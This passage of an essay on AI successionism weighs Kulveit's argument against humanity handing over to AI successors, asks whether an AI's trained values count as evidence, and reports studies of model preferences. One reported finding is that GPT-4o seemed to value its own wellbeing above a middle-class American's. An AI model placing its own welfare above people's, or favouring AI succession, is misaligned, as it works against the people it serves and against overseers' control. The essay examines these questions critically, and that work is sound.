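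Shiller also rules out force, so he and Kulveit agree about more than their conclusions suggest. But Kulveit denies that people now alive have the right to choose extinction for everyone who might come after them. He would prefer humanity to become wiser first, and he accepts that a wiser humanity might eventually decide to hand over to AI successors. If digital minds could live much better lives, waiting would be a loss, since fewer of them would exist in the meantime. But unlike extinction, a decision to wait could be reversed, because humanity could still hand over later.

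### Where a standard comes from

Kulveit's essay is mainly about why successionist ideas spread. He thinks people who build AI and believe it may be catastrophic feel a painful tension, because they want to see themselves as good. The idea that AI deserves to replace humanity relieves this tension by letting them see themselves as heroes. The explanation is plausible, and something similar probably helped better-use arguments spread among settlers, who could tell themselves that taking land was a gift to mankind. But a convenient idea can still be true. Kulveit sets aside the question of whether successionism is true for most of the essay, and gives his reasons for thinking it false in an appendix.

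The same distinction applies to a successor's values. They might come from its training data, its designers' instructions or an accident, but none of these origins would by itself make them wrong. Human values come from evolution, upbringing and historical accident. People care about their children partly because ancestors who didn't care left fewer descendants, but that is no reason to stop caring. Human origins would not make a successor's values right either. This holds even if future machines are our "mind children", as the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Kulveit quotes, called them, because children can have terrible values.

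Where a judgment comes from matters when someone offers it as evidence. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is sometimes right, but nobody can learn the temperature from it, because it gives the same reading at any temperature. Similarly, if a company had trained an AI to call data centres the best use of land, the AI's verdict would not be evidence that they are. Its arguments might still be good, but people would have to judge them on their merits.

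Researchers have begun to study what current AI systems seem to value. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models to choose between two outcomes, then scored the outcomes to best predict those choices. Larger models chose more consistently. The researchers also varied the number of lives at stake to estimate how many lives in one country a model would trade for one life in another. GPT-4o's choices implied a rate of about ten American lives to one Japanese life. The model also seemed to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

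These results suggest that a model's choices can follow a standard that few people would defend and its developers probably didn't intend. But the models had to pick one of the two outcomes, so they had no direct way to rate the lives equally. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' stated preferences can change a lot when researchers present the questions differently. A rate of ten to one in one format is therefore weak evidence that the model would act on that rate elsewhere.

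Training data can also make a model more likely to show a behaviour that has no obvious connection to the data, as Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) found in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*.

A current AI model might say that AI would use the world's resources better than people would, or that people should stay in charge. Either answer might reflect the wording of the question or something in the model's training. Kulveit notes that companies have reasons to make their models seem harmless and content to serve, while chatbots that claim to be conscious may attract more help from users. Neither answer would be good evidence about which use of resources is better, though the model might give reasons that people could check.
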